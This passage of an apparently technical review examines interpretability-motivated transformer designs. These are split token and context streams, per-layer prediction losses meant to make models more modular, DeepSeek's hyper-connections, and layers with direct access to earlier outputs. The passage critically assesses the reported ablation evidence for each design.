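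Kerce and Fox tested whether the two streams did different work by removing each from a trained model. Setting the token stream to zero raised the loss by 36%, and setting the context stream to zero raised it by 9.5%. Replacing the token stream with the embeddings of random tokens raised the loss by 28%. Kerce and Fox write that random embeddings did more damage than zeros, which contradicts these figures.

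The difference between the streams shows only that the model depends more on one than on the other. Kerce and Fox interpret it as confirmation that the streams have separate functions, but it could also arise if both held the same kinds of information and one held more. A better test would patch one stream at a time from another text and check which aspects of the prediction change.

### Requiring a prediction at every layer

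Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, combined a frozen token stream with a further constraint. The model applies the unembedding after every layer and is penalized if the resulting prediction is poor. With six layers, the training loss is

final loss + 0.1 × (1/6 × loss after layer 0 + 2/6 × loss after layer 1 + … + 5/6 × loss after layer 4)

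The extra losses in effect train the model to make the logit lens work at all depths. They encourage a common format for one variable, the next-token prediction, without constraining the rest of the state. The top prediction had settled by layer 1 for 26% of tokens, compared with 5% in a control model that differed only in lacking these losses.

Kerce argues that the extra losses also make the model more modular, citing the finding that removing attention heads had 5 to 23 times as much effect as in the control. The table shows the average change in the probability of the correct answer.

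| Task | Cases | Extra losses | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a word's capital letter | 8 | −11.4% | −2.1% |
| Choosing a pronoun's gender | 16 | −2.0% | −0.3% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (Winograd schemas) | 50 | +1.15% | +0.05% |

The ratio of 23 comes from the last row, where the 95% confidence intervals for both models include zero. A heat map in the same paper shows −2.7% and −0.7% for capital letters, instead of −11.4% and −2.1%. The largest effect in that heat map is −3.3%, for the control on pronoun gender after the heads associated with capital letters were removed. With so few cases, these figures are weak evidence for any general difference.

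The choice of heads also limits the comparison. Kerce removed heads with the same index numbers from both models, although different heads can learn the same function in separate training runs. All the removed heads were in the last layer, so no later layer could have compensated for their removal in either model.

Even a large, reliable effect from removing a component would show only that the component is necessary and that the model has no adequate backup for it. Testing whether the component is a module requires replacing it. Kerce did show finer control over one behaviour, capitalization. Scaling the heads between zero and 1.5 times their normal strength changed it smoothly, over a range about four times as wide as in the control. The paper does not report how the extra losses affected the quality of the model's text predictions.

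### Wider streams and direct access to earlier layers

Other designs give layers more access to earlier results. DeepSeek's V4-Flash uses parallel residual streams, an arrangement called hyper-connections. Its four streams together carry 16,384 numbers per token across each boundary.

Every layer can use all of these streams, so they are not necessarily separate channels. Mixing them multiplies whole vectors by single weights, so an engineer could rotate every stream in the same way without changing the output, but generally could not rotate each one differently. The streams therefore share one coordinate system, as the layers of a standard transformer do.

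DeepSeek's constraint on the mixing matrices preserves the sum of the streams but not the differences between them. Suppose two streams hold the numbers 8 and 0, and at every layer each stream keeps three quarters of its value and takes a quarter of the other's. The numbers become 6 and 2, then 5 and 3. They still add up to 8, but the difference has shrunk from 8 to 2. To keep two kinds of content apart, a model would have to learn mixing weights that leave the streams nearly unmixed. The results of *Ablate and Rescue* suggest that a trained model can distinguish somewhat between its streams.

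A more radical change would give each layer direct access to the separate outputs of all earlier layers, not just their sum. The states at one layer boundary would then no longer be enough to determine the model's output. In a 36-layer model, computing the output from the last layer onward would require the embedding and 35 separate updates for every token.

Direct access would also counteract erasure, the main way a standard transformer can keep a result from later layers. In the small model that Janiak and colleagues studied, a later layer with direct access to layer 0 would still receive the erased output in full. A designer could also use these connections to enforce encapsulation, by fixing some of their weights at zero and removing the ordinary skip path. Each layer would then receive only the outputs the designer chose, but training would still determine what those outputs meant.
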